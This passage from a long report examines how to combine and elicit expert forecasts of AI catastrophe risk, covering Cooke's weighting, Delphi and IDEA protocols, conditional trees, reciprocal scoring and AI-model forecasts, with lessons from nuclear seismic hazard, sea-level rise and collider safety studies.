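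4. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow.
5. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration falls below a cutoff. The analyst uses these weights in a linear pool of the experts' answers to the real questions.

The calibration score largely determines how much weight each expert gets. Suppose 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true values fall in one expert's four ranges, and 4, 6, 6 and 4 fall in another's. The second expert made her middle ranges too narrow, so eight true values fell in the outer two, where only two were expected. By the usual approximation, the first expert scores 0.83 and the second 0.006. Even if the second is 50 percent more informative, the first gets about 99 percent of their combined weight.

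Researchers have argued about how much Cooke's weights improve on equal weights. The method looks good on the questions used to set the weights, so a fair test has to hold some questions back. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 by removing one question at a time in 14 earlier studies. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in nine of them, and chance would produce nine or more wins about one time in five. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight in the forecast for that question. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every way of dividing the questions in 62 studies and found an advantage for Cooke's weights.

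Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 newer studies, using 80 percent of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Cooke's weights outperformed equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. On the held-back questions, the weighted pools had about three-quarters of the calibration score of the equal-weight pools but scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative, so the result depends on how one values precision. Someone planning for a disaster might reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges that equal weights produce.

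A minister could ask her experts test questions about next year's AI benchmarks, company revenues or security failures, and give more weight to those who answer more accurately. These weights would be useful for forecasting AI progress. They would help with forecasting catastrophe only if people who are good at such questions are also better at judging the risk of extinction. The 2022 tournament found no relationship between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

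### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) proposed a method that needs no track record. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their standard example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to say yes. So "no" gets more votes than people predicted, and the method picks it even though most people voted yes. Across a range of such questions, the method made about 21 percent fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

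This method works when the informed minority understands the majority's mistake and the majority doesn't know that a better answer exists. That hardly describes the AI dispute, in which each side knows the other's position and can explain it. In the 2022 tournament, the most worried participants overestimated how worried others would be. This method would count such overestimates against the worried participants' answer, even if they showed only that worried people talk mostly to one another.

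### From months to decades

The tests so far are of very little help to the minister in choosing between 10.1 and 1.7 percent, because most of them use questions on which the two rules nearly agree. For example, if one forecaster says 30 percent and another says 50, the linear pool is 40 percent and the logarithmic pool is 39.6.

The Good Judgment Project also recorded probabilities only in whole percentage points, so nobody could enter 0.12 percent. In their 2022 analysis, Satopää and colleagues replaced forecasts of zero with 1 percent. Replacing the forecast of the minister's skeptic with 1 percent would raise the logarithmic pool from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between forecasts this low. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 10.1 percent scores 0.010 and one of 1.7 percent scores 0.0003. That difference is smaller than the one between forecasts of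 50 and 51 percent for an event that doesn't happen.

To test the rules properly, researchers would need many comparable cases. If a forecast of 10 percent is right, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n independent cases is 0.9 to the power n, so researchers would need 29 cases without a catastrophe to reject the forecast at the usual 5 percent level.

| Forecast | Cases without a catastrophe needed to reject it |
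|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1.7% | 175 |
| 0.12% | about 2,500 |

We can observe only once whether AI causes a catastrophe this century, so that outcome can't show how accurate a pooling rule is over many forecasts. Researchers could still test the rule on other subjects by collecting a few hundred short-run questions about unlikely events on which experts disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. The results would show how the rule handles such disagreements in general, but not whether AI resembles the other subjects.

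Long-range evidence is scarce. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Some of them could not be fully scored until 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The nuclear weapons result gives some support to the idea that domain knowledge can help over decades, but the study compares forecasters rather than ways of combining their forecasts. Both kinds of event had also happened many times before, unlike an AI catastrophe.

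Combining several people's forecasts should also help over long horizons, because it cancels individual mistakes. On the 38 resolved questions of the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though extending existing trends did as well as the median. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats five out of six others. The minister can therefore trust the median of eleven skeptics more than the opinion of any one skeptic, and likewise for the worried side, but combining forecasts cannot remove a mistake that a whole camp shares.

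Methods that learn from past results carry over much less well to AI catastrophe, because extremizing factors and expert weights have to be estimated from similar questions with known answers, and there are none. Even within the tournament, Satopää and colleagues found that fitted corrections could add noise to the longest-range forecasts, made only about two months ahead. Prediction markets did best among methods that needed no past results, but they could not pay traders who correctly bet on human extinction.

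For long-range questions, Satopää and colleagues recommend giving forecasters relevant base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened, and then averaging their forecasts on a scale much like log-odds. That would favor the logarithmic pool if the two sides could agree on a base rate and then differed only by random error. But the two sides in the AI dispute disagree mainly about the base rate, so the minister has no tested rule for combining their forecasts and must rely on her judgment of why they differ.

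## Which ways of questioning experts make their disagreement smaller or more useful?

The minister's choice of pooling rule depends on why the experts disagree, and better questioning can help her find out. **Elicitation** is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and reasons from experts. It should remove disagreement that comes only from wording, identify the reasons for real disagreement, and record what remains without inventing a consensus. These aims can conflict, because pressure to agree makes answers more alike whether or not anyone has learned anything.

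### Answering in rounds

In the Delphi method, which the MIT study used, experts may revise their answers after each round. The answers and reasons circulate without names, so experts have less reason to defer to a famous colleague, such as a Turing Award winner. Saeri and colleagues add that the rounds reduce "artificial disagreement", which arises when people misunderstand a definition or haven't thought the question through.

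More rounds of questioning cannot fix a poorly designed scale. The study's top level of harm included both a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in, which Saeri and colleagues concede might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Two experts who both gave a risk 20 percent may therefore have had very different disasters in mind. Asking experts to write down their reasons can expose such problems. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, for which the scale had no category. Several experts wrote that their ratings of it reflected uncertainty about the framing, and the researchers left it out of their main chart.

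The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply it in four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert makes an estimate alone.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compare estimates, and superforecasters probe their reasoning.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert may revise.
4. **Aggregate.** The organizers combine the revised estimates.

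For every quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies in that range. Asking for more than a best guess should reduce overconfidence, and it also shows how firm a disagreement is. A skeptic whose best guess is 0.12 percent but finds 5 percent plausible is much closer to the worried side than one who rules out anything above 0.2 percent.

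Discussion can make people agree without making them more accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz and colleagues, 2011), 144 people estimated geographical facts and crime statistics. Those who saw other people's estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. But *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999), a review of earlier experiments, found that Delphi panels beat a simple combination of people's separate answers in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two.

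Sharing reasons probably helps more than sharing numbers. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters assigned to teams, where they could discuss their reasoning, were more accurate than those working alone. But researchers could check the answers to all the project's questions, so its results don't show how discussion affects estimates of extinction risk.

The minister should therefore keep the experts' answers from both before and after the discussion. She needs the early answers for pooling because the experts formed them separately. The later ones are more useful if each expert explains any change. A drop from 20 to 10 percent is informative if a colleague pointed out a safeguard the expert had overlooked, but not if the expert moved only because everyone else was lower.

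### Very small probabilities

The format of a question matters most when the probabilities are very small. In research connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X". But only the second group saw examples of rare events, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the format.

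Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, found that the format of the answer scale affected professionals' judgments in their own field. They asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists how likely patients were to harm someone after leaving hospital. The clinicians gave lower probabilities when the scale offered more small numbers to choose from, even after instruction in how to make such judgments. They also gave lower answers on a scale of frequencies, such as 10 out of 100, than on a scale of probabilities.

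These effects can determine the pooled estimate. Suppose one expert says 20 percent, and a second would say either 5 percent or 1 in 15 million, depending on the format. Switching from the second expert's higher answer to the lower one reduces the linear pool from 12.5 percent to 10 percent, but reduces the logarithmic pool from about 10 percent to 0.013 percent.

An interviewer can ask for the same probability in both formats and have the expert reconcile the answers. The interviewer can also check whether the expert's probabilities are consistent with each other. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, built such a check into a survey on AI extinction. For example, if an expert sees a 5 percent chance of an accident that would raise her forecast of extinction to 4 percent, her current forecast should be at least 0.2 percent, so it cannot be 0.1 percent. The check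 doesn't show which answer she should change, but it makes her reconsider the 0.1 percent.

### Breaking a risk into stages

Even when two experts understand a question in the same way, a single number from each does not show where they part company. Murray and colleagues divide a risk into parts that experts can estimate separately. Their method has six steps. The researchers choose representative scenarios, divide each into measurable parts, and estimate those parts as they would be without AI. They then choose test results that indicate what AI can do, ask experts how AI with those abilities would change each part, and combine the answers. They developed the method on cyberattacks, for which the basic calculation is

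expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected damage rises to $80 million a year.

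The questions about AI are specific. An expert might have to suppose that a certain coding task is the hardest a model can solve, then estimate the chance that a criminal group using the model could write a particular kind of malware. She makes this estimate for about five levels of model ability. Two experts who disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level can still both estimate what would happen if it did, so this approach separates disputes about timing from disputes about danger.

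Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer was paying attention. They gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to assess, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, in a field with many past incidents to compare against.

Errors compound when experts estimate a chain of many steps. Suppose an attack needs six steps and each has a true success rate of 50 percent, so 1.6 percent of attacks succeed. An expert who says 70 percent for every step gets a total of 11.8 percent, and one who says 30 percent gets 0.07 percent. Each is wrong by only 20 percentage points per step, but their totals differ by a factor of 161. An expert who said 70 percent for three steps and 30 percent for the other three would get 0.9 percent, which is much closer to the truth because the overestimates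 and underestimates partly cancel. However, a person's general outlook probably pushes most of her estimates in the same direction.

Finer stages create other problems. Experts may imagine different mechanisms for the same step, so their combined answers may describe an attack that couldn't happen. The model omits routes that nobody thought of, which lowers the total. It treats the routes it does include as independent. Two routes with a 20 percent chance each would therefore give a 36 percent chance that at least one works, but if both depend on the same weakness, the true chance could be as low as 20 percent. The model also doesn't allow for more criminals joining in as attacks become easier. If the number of groups in the example rose from 50 to 75, the damage would be $120 million instead of $80 million.

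Murray and colleagues also say that the method probably underestimates risk when a few extreme disasters account for much of the harm, and they recommend modeling those disasters separately. Extinction is one such disaster. They intend the method to cover loss of control too, but it starts from the level of risk without AI, and loss of control has no such baseline. Decomposition is therefore more useful for finding where experts disagree about AI catastrophe than for estimating the total risk reliably.

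The method preserves disagreement well. Each run of a computer simulation takes all its estimates from one randomly chosen expert, so different experts' views of the chain are never mixed. For the two invented experts in the first section, this would give an average risk of 10.1 percent, rather than the 4.1 percent produced by averaging their estimates step by step. It would also show that the average comes from two very different opinions.

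### Finding the questions that would change minds

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports an example from a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

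Such a difference doesn't always measure cause and effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, point out that forecasters who think masks save lives might still expect more COVID-19 deaths if a government requires masks than if it doesn't. This is because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Experts could likewise put the risk of AI catastrophe higher if strict laws pass than if they don't, because frightening accidents make such laws more likely. To learn whether a law would help, the minister should ask the experts to suppose that it takes effect at once and that everything else starts out the same.

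The Forecasting Research Institute builds conditional trees from conditional forecasts to find cruxes. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that probability a great deal. Most worked forward through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, with each event building on the last. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each of the most promising ones.

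The score for a question is its expected effect on a person's forecast. If U is extinction and c is the possible crux,

value = P(c) × D[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U | not c), P(U)]

where D measures the distance between a new probability q and an old one p:

D[q, p] = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

A dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen scores low, as does a likely event that wouldn't change the forecast. McCaslin and colleagues then divide the value by its maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether U will happen. If p is a person's current probability of U, that maximum is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The result is the share of the person's uncertainty about U that the answer is expected to remove.

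In the earlier example, someone at 20 percent would move to 28 percent if an event with a 35 percent chance happened, and to 15.7 percent if it did not. Her question about that event has a value of 0.0104 out of a possible 0.50, or 2.1 percent. A skeptic at 0.12 percent sees a 1 percent chance of an event that would move him to 1 percent. His question has a value of only 0.00013, but out of a possible 0.0093, or 1.4 percent. Without dividing by the maximum possible value, her question would look about 80 times as valuable as his, because he starts closer to certainty.

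The superforecasters also scored ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

| Question | Origin | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems bar many people from money, voting, movement or other basics | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
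| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor's bet on the Turing test | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites. But the sites had not chosen their questions to be informative about extinction, so the comparison favored the interview questions. The sample was also very small, at eight people, so one strong opinion could move a question far up the ranking.

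The question about people losing access to money or voting was the most informative of the 2030 questions for both the superforecasters and a separate group of 11 worried experts. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems in one country froze the assets of at least 1 percent of the population for more than a year. A yes would multiply the superforecasters' estimates by about 13 and the experts' by about 1.9. Applied to the group averages of 0.25 and 16.8 percent, these factors give about 3 and 32 percent. The experts' estimate would then be about ten times the superforecasters', down from 67 times, but the gap in percentage points would be wider.

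A question can be informative without bringing people closer to agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues use a separate score, the value of discrimination, to measure how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. A minister who has to act should care more about information than agreement. If an event would alarm both sides, she can plan for it now, even if they would still disagree after it happened.

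### Paying experts to predict one another

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions that would resolve too late for ordinary prizes. In the version Karger and colleagues propose, the organizers divide good forecasters into two teams, and each person's prize depends on how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to try hard to get the right answer, her best prediction of its median is her own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as the natural point for everyone to converge on.

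Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another could agree on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and winning a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they should do it too. But this depends on everyone trusting at least one person's effort and expecting serious work to lead to the same answer.

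Researchers tested whether people forecast as well when rewarded for predicting a panel of superforecasters as when rewarded for predicting the outcome. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Some could win money for being close to the truth, some for being close to the panel, and some by lottery. The median errors were −0.53 for the truth group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group, on a scale where lower is better. Predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting the outcome, though it did slightly worse when the researchers scored people's whole range of estimates. The experiment did not test the main objection, that the panel itself may be systematically wrong, because there was little reason to expect such errors from superforecasters on topics like the weather.

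That objection is that the method rewards conformity. Karger and colleagues' own model shows how this could happen. A forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize will report

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her prediction of the panel's answer) / (α + π)

where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the strength of the prize. In the model, everyone's evidence is unbiased, so she predicts that the panel will agree with her and reports her honest opinion. The two sides of the AI dispute know that they disagree. If a worried expert believes 20 percent, expects the panel to say 1 percent, and gives the prize three times the weight of the truth, she will report about 5.8 percent.

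Forecasters may also ignore evidence that they think the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent. The teams in their own study of COVID-19 policies had a dozen people, which raises that chance to 28 percent.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend judging forecasters partly on how well they predict one another's views about which questions are revealing and which explanations are insightful. The method seems more useful here for those judgments than for scoring estimates of the probability of extinction. A decision maker could also pay each side for accurately predicting the other's median forecast, and ask for its own forecast separately. Large errors would reveal misunderstandings,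 and nobody would have to disguise an opinion to earn the payment.

### A question that experts misread

LEAP's scenario question, whose average answer of 23 percent the institute first misreported as the probability of rapid AI progress, shows what can go wrong when experts predict one another. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions that LEAP's report had run together:

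- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" more often than any other answer?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked about the share, but a footnote described the question about the panel's most common choice.

An expert's probability that AI progress will be rapid can differ from her forecast of the share of a panel that will choose "rapid." Suppose she sees a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 percent if it does not. Her expected share is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. That is her best answer if the organizers score squared errors, as LEAP does. If they scored absolute errors, she should say 20 percent, the share she expects in the more likely case that progress is not rapid.

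Correcting the report could not establish what respondents had meant, because some may have given a probability and others a share. The question, including its descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

The institute reasonably wanted forecasts it could score. In 2030 people may still dispute whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. titotal suggests asking first for each expert's own probability, without scoring it, and then for a prediction about the panel. This adds one question and separates an expert's view of AI from her view of her colleagues. Asking a few experts in a trial to explain in their own words what they thought they were estimating would probably have caught the problem before the survey went out.

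### Asking AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (11 September 2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models. At launch, it reported the unweighted median of forecasts from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The models estimated the chance that AI would be the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity.

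| By | AIRO, median of four models | LEAP, median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Some of the difference may come from wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", and a disaster in which terrorists used AI to help make a virus might fit one description better than the other.

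For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The median of the four forecasts implies that the middle two both lie between 4.5 and 7.5 percent, so three models roughly agreed and one was much lower. This range is narrow compared with the human dispute, but that does not mean the models have settled anything.

All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and were trained on much of the same writing, probably including some of the experts' published forecasts. A model trained on text in which experts put the risk at 2 or 5 percent may be repeating those figures with small adjustments. Developers also train models in how to discuss contested subjects, which could shift their answers in either direction.

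Nobody has measured how closely the models' errors on catastrophe forecasts are related. If the correlation were 0.8, the four models would count as about 1.2 independent ones under the formula for dependent experts. That figure leaves out errors the models share with the people whose work they learned from. Murray and colleagues went further and had one model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups, but the five roles are not five sources of evidence, because the same model played them all.

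Models could still add something by reasoning better than people do about the same evidence. They match superforecasters on ForecastBench, so their forecasts deserve weight on similar questions. But those questions resolve soon, and short-run accuracy did not predict people's views on long-run risk in the 2022 tournament. Researchers could better test the models' independence by looking in their reasons for arguments that no human panel had raised, then checking whether experts find those arguments convincing. They could also compare models exposed to published risk estimates with models that were not.

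Models can be questioned repeatedly without fatigue, so AIRO can cover many harms, thresholds and dates, and repeat its questions whenever the news changes. It also asks for forecasts that depend on how capable AI becomes. When AIRO asked each model to assume that progress over the next six months would be at the 75th percentile of the model's own expectations, the ensemble forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

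Before asking any expert to spend an hour on a draft question, the minister's staff could put it to the models in fifty wordings, with answers in both percentages and odds. If the answers vary widely, the question probably needs rewriting. The minister should also publish the models' estimates separately from the human panel's, since averaging them would count the experts' opinions twice.

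## How have other fields acted on opposed expert estimates of disaster?

A minister whose experts cannot agree can look at how other authorities have handled similar problems. In the 1980s, two studies of earthquake risk at the same US nuclear plants produced very different estimates. Climate scientists have had to tell coastal planners how far the sea might rise without knowing how fast the Antarctic ice could collapse. Physicists have had to show that new particle colliders would not destroy the Earth.

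### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the country's nuclear regulator to reconsider the chance of a large earthquake along the eastern seaboard, like the one that struck Charleston in 1886. The regulator paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at all 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. It also encouraged the power industry to do its own study, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) carried out for 56 of the sites. Both teams estimated the yearly chance that the ground at each site would shake harder than a given level.

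According to a later review by the National Research Council, the two studies ranked the sites in much the same order, but Livermore's mean estimates were consistently higher than EPRI's, some by orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer. The Department of Energy (1992) recommended dividing Livermore's medians by 1.2 to allow for the difference, although at two sites in the review Livermore's median was well above EPRI's.

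The means differed so much partly because Livermore had only five experts on ground motion, meaning how strongly an earthquake shakes the ground at a given distance, and one of them gave answers far outside the range of the other four. If four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 4,800, or 21 times the median.

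Livermore had also asked its 11 experts on earthquake frequency a question that was hard to answer well. The number N of earthquakes of magnitude m or more in a year roughly follows the rule

log N = a − bm

The experts gave a value for a and a value for b, each with its own uncertainty, but the two are linked. Suppose an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more has been recorded every four years. The pair a = 2.6 and b = 0.8 fits that record as well as the pair a = 3.4 and b = 1.0. The first pair implies a magnitude 7 earthquake every 1,000 years, and the second implies one every 4,000 years. A computer that treats the two uncertainties as separate will sometimes combine the higher a with the lower b, which implies a magnitude 7 earthquake every 160 years and far more small earthquakes than anyone has recorded.

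In 1992 and 1993 Livermore interviewed its experts again and asked directly how often they expected earthquakes of two particular sizes. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) reports the results. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank considerably. Livermore also combined the ground-motion experts' answers into a single model. Together, these changes cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity.

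The National Research Council considered the remaining gap satisfactory. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 194* notes that Livermore's estimates stayed systematically higher for events with a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, which usually matter most for a plant's safety.

### What the regulator did

Without waiting to find out which study was right, the regulator began having plants examined in 1991 to see whether they could withstand more shaking than they were designed for. In 1993 it joined the Department of Energy and EPRI in setting up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Some sponsors wanted the committee to resolve the dispute, but its members concluded that the differences came more from procedure than from geology, so they decided to write rules for future studies instead.

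*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) sets out the committee's procedure. In its most demanding form, a panel of experts works from the same data and meets in a series of workshops. Supporters of each model explain it and answer challenges. The panelists then stop acting as advocates and evaluate every model, including their rivals'. Each panelist gives her own probability distribution, then a second one for what the wider scientific community would think if it had seen the same data and heard the same arguments. A facilitator combines the answers, and independent reviewers follow the work from the start.

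The aim is to represent the "center, body, and range" of informed opinion, so the panel does not have to agree on which model is correct. Budnitz and colleagues tested this in workshops on ground motion. The experts still disagreed about which single model they would choose, but when the organizers asked them to divide weight among all the models, their answers were very similar.

Some people took this for a poll of the profession, so in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed the wording. Studies must now cover the range of "technically defensible interpretations", which includes any interpretation that survives scrutiny, regardless of how many people hold it. The rules also let the facilitator give less weight to an expert's view if it remains far from the others and has little support in data or logic.

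Estimates still changed under the new procedure. In a trial at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, it put the shaking expected with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 at 0.45 times the acceleration of gravity, up from 0.28 in Livermore's revised estimate. Most of the increase came from treating eastern Tennessee as a separate earthquake zone. The regulator calculated that the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core had risen from about 1 in 100,000 to 1.8 in 100,000, and took no further action at the time.

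The Nuclear Regulatory Commission returned to the question in 2005, after new research suggested higher hazards at several plants. Its *Issue 199* describes how staff ran the calculations with hazard curves from EPRI and Livermore and a newer set from the Geological Survey. The estimated chance of core damage was at or below 1 in 10,000 per year at every plant, so the regulator saw no immediate danger. But the estimate had risen enough at some plants to justify more work. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, the regulator asked every US plant to re-evaluate its earthquake hazard. Munson, Ake and colleagues published the results in *Seismic Hazard Evaluations for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2021), almost 40 years after the Geological Survey's letter.

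### Would the same procedure work for AI?

In the earthquake dispute, Livermore's own researchers traced most of the gap between the estimates to the way the experts had been questioned. This is a reason not to assume bias when experts disagree, because the industry's study gave the lower estimates, which could easily have looked like self-interest.

For AI, better questions have already removed much of the apparent disagreement between surveys. But the gap between 20 and 0.12 percent remained after both groups had answered the same question, and one outlier cannot explain it because both figures are medians.

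SSHAC's distinction between advocates and evaluators would still be useful. A facilitator could ask Hinton and LeCun how much weight an informed person should give to each serious account of where AI is heading, including the accounts they reject. Their answers might be closer than their personal estimates. But the facilitator would have to decide which accounts are technically defensible, and the two sides disagree about that too. Seismologists can reject a model that predicts too many small earthquakes. They have about 300 years of records for the eastern United States, and an accepted rule for estimating how often large earthquakes happen from how often small ones do. Nobody has found a rule for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe from incidents like the Hugging Face hack.

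A seismologist can estimate earthquake hazard without predicting what regulators will do, because building codes don't affect earthquakes. An AI expert's estimate depends on what governments and companies do, and the estimate may change how they act. Many AI experts also work for the companies whose products they are assessing, whereas few seismologists build nuclear plants.

### How far the sea could rise

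In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. The top of that range was not the worst case, because it left out rapid changes in the flow of ice into the sea, which scientists could not yet model well enough.

Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall questioned ice-sheet experts and weighted their answers by Cooke's method. In *An Expert Judgement Assessment of Future Sea Level Rise from the Ice Sheets* (2013), they reported a median estimate that melting ice sheets would raise sea level 29 centimeters by 2100, with a 5 percent chance of more than 84. The experts were undecided whether the recent loss of ice was a lasting trend or natural variation.

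Bamber, Aspinall and three colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts and published the results in 2019 as *Ice Sheet Contributions to Future Sea-Level Rise from Structured Expert Judgment*.

| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | 5% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

In the hotter case, total sea level rise, including other causes such as the expansion of warmer water, had a 5 percent chance of exceeding 238 centimeters. The top of the IPCC's 2013 range was 98 centimeters. Bamber and his colleagues concluded that experts had become less certain since that report, so further research had widened the range of opinion.

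The IPCC kept the experts' high figures separate from its main projection of sea level rise. For very high emissions, it projected in 2021 a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimeters by 2100, based only on processes that scientists understand reasonably well. It added that a rise approaching two meters "cannot be ruled out", and labeled that statement low confidence. Planners have used both figures. The US government's 2022 scenarios for coastal planning run from 0.3 to 2 meters.

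The IPCC separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and "likely" means at least 66 percent. Confidence depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. We can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Someone might also give a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do most jobs by 2040, but with low confidence, because another year of evidence could change the figure greatly.

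A minister could report AI risk in the same way. She might publish a central range for harms that most experts can assess, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and state separately that an existential catastrophe this century cannot be ruled out, with low confidence in any figure. This would keep readers from mistaking an average of 10.1 percent for a measurement. She should also give the numbers, because the IPCC's terms are too coarse for this dispute. "Unlikely" means 0 to 33 percent, which includes both 20 percent and 0.12 percent. "Cannot be ruled out" is even vaguer, and a planner could not use it to decide how much to spend.

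The IPCC also makes a separate projection for each level of emissions, so it doesn't have to predict policy. LEAP similarly has separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. But climate scientists can calculate roughly how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, and they can check their models against satellite measurements of the ice and geological evidence of past collapses. There is no comparable calculation for how much a given safety rule would reduce the risk from AI.

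### When the safety analysis may be wrong

In the collider dispute, official risk estimates were extremely low, and critics doubted whether anyone could know a risk that precisely. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below 1 in 500 million per year of operation, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars we can see.

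The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the laboratory's argument that it was safe. If such disasters were common, only people on lucky planets would be around to study the question, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the laboratory's conclusion was right.

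Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, draw a general lesson. A safety analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability that matters also has to allow for the chance that the argument is unsound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

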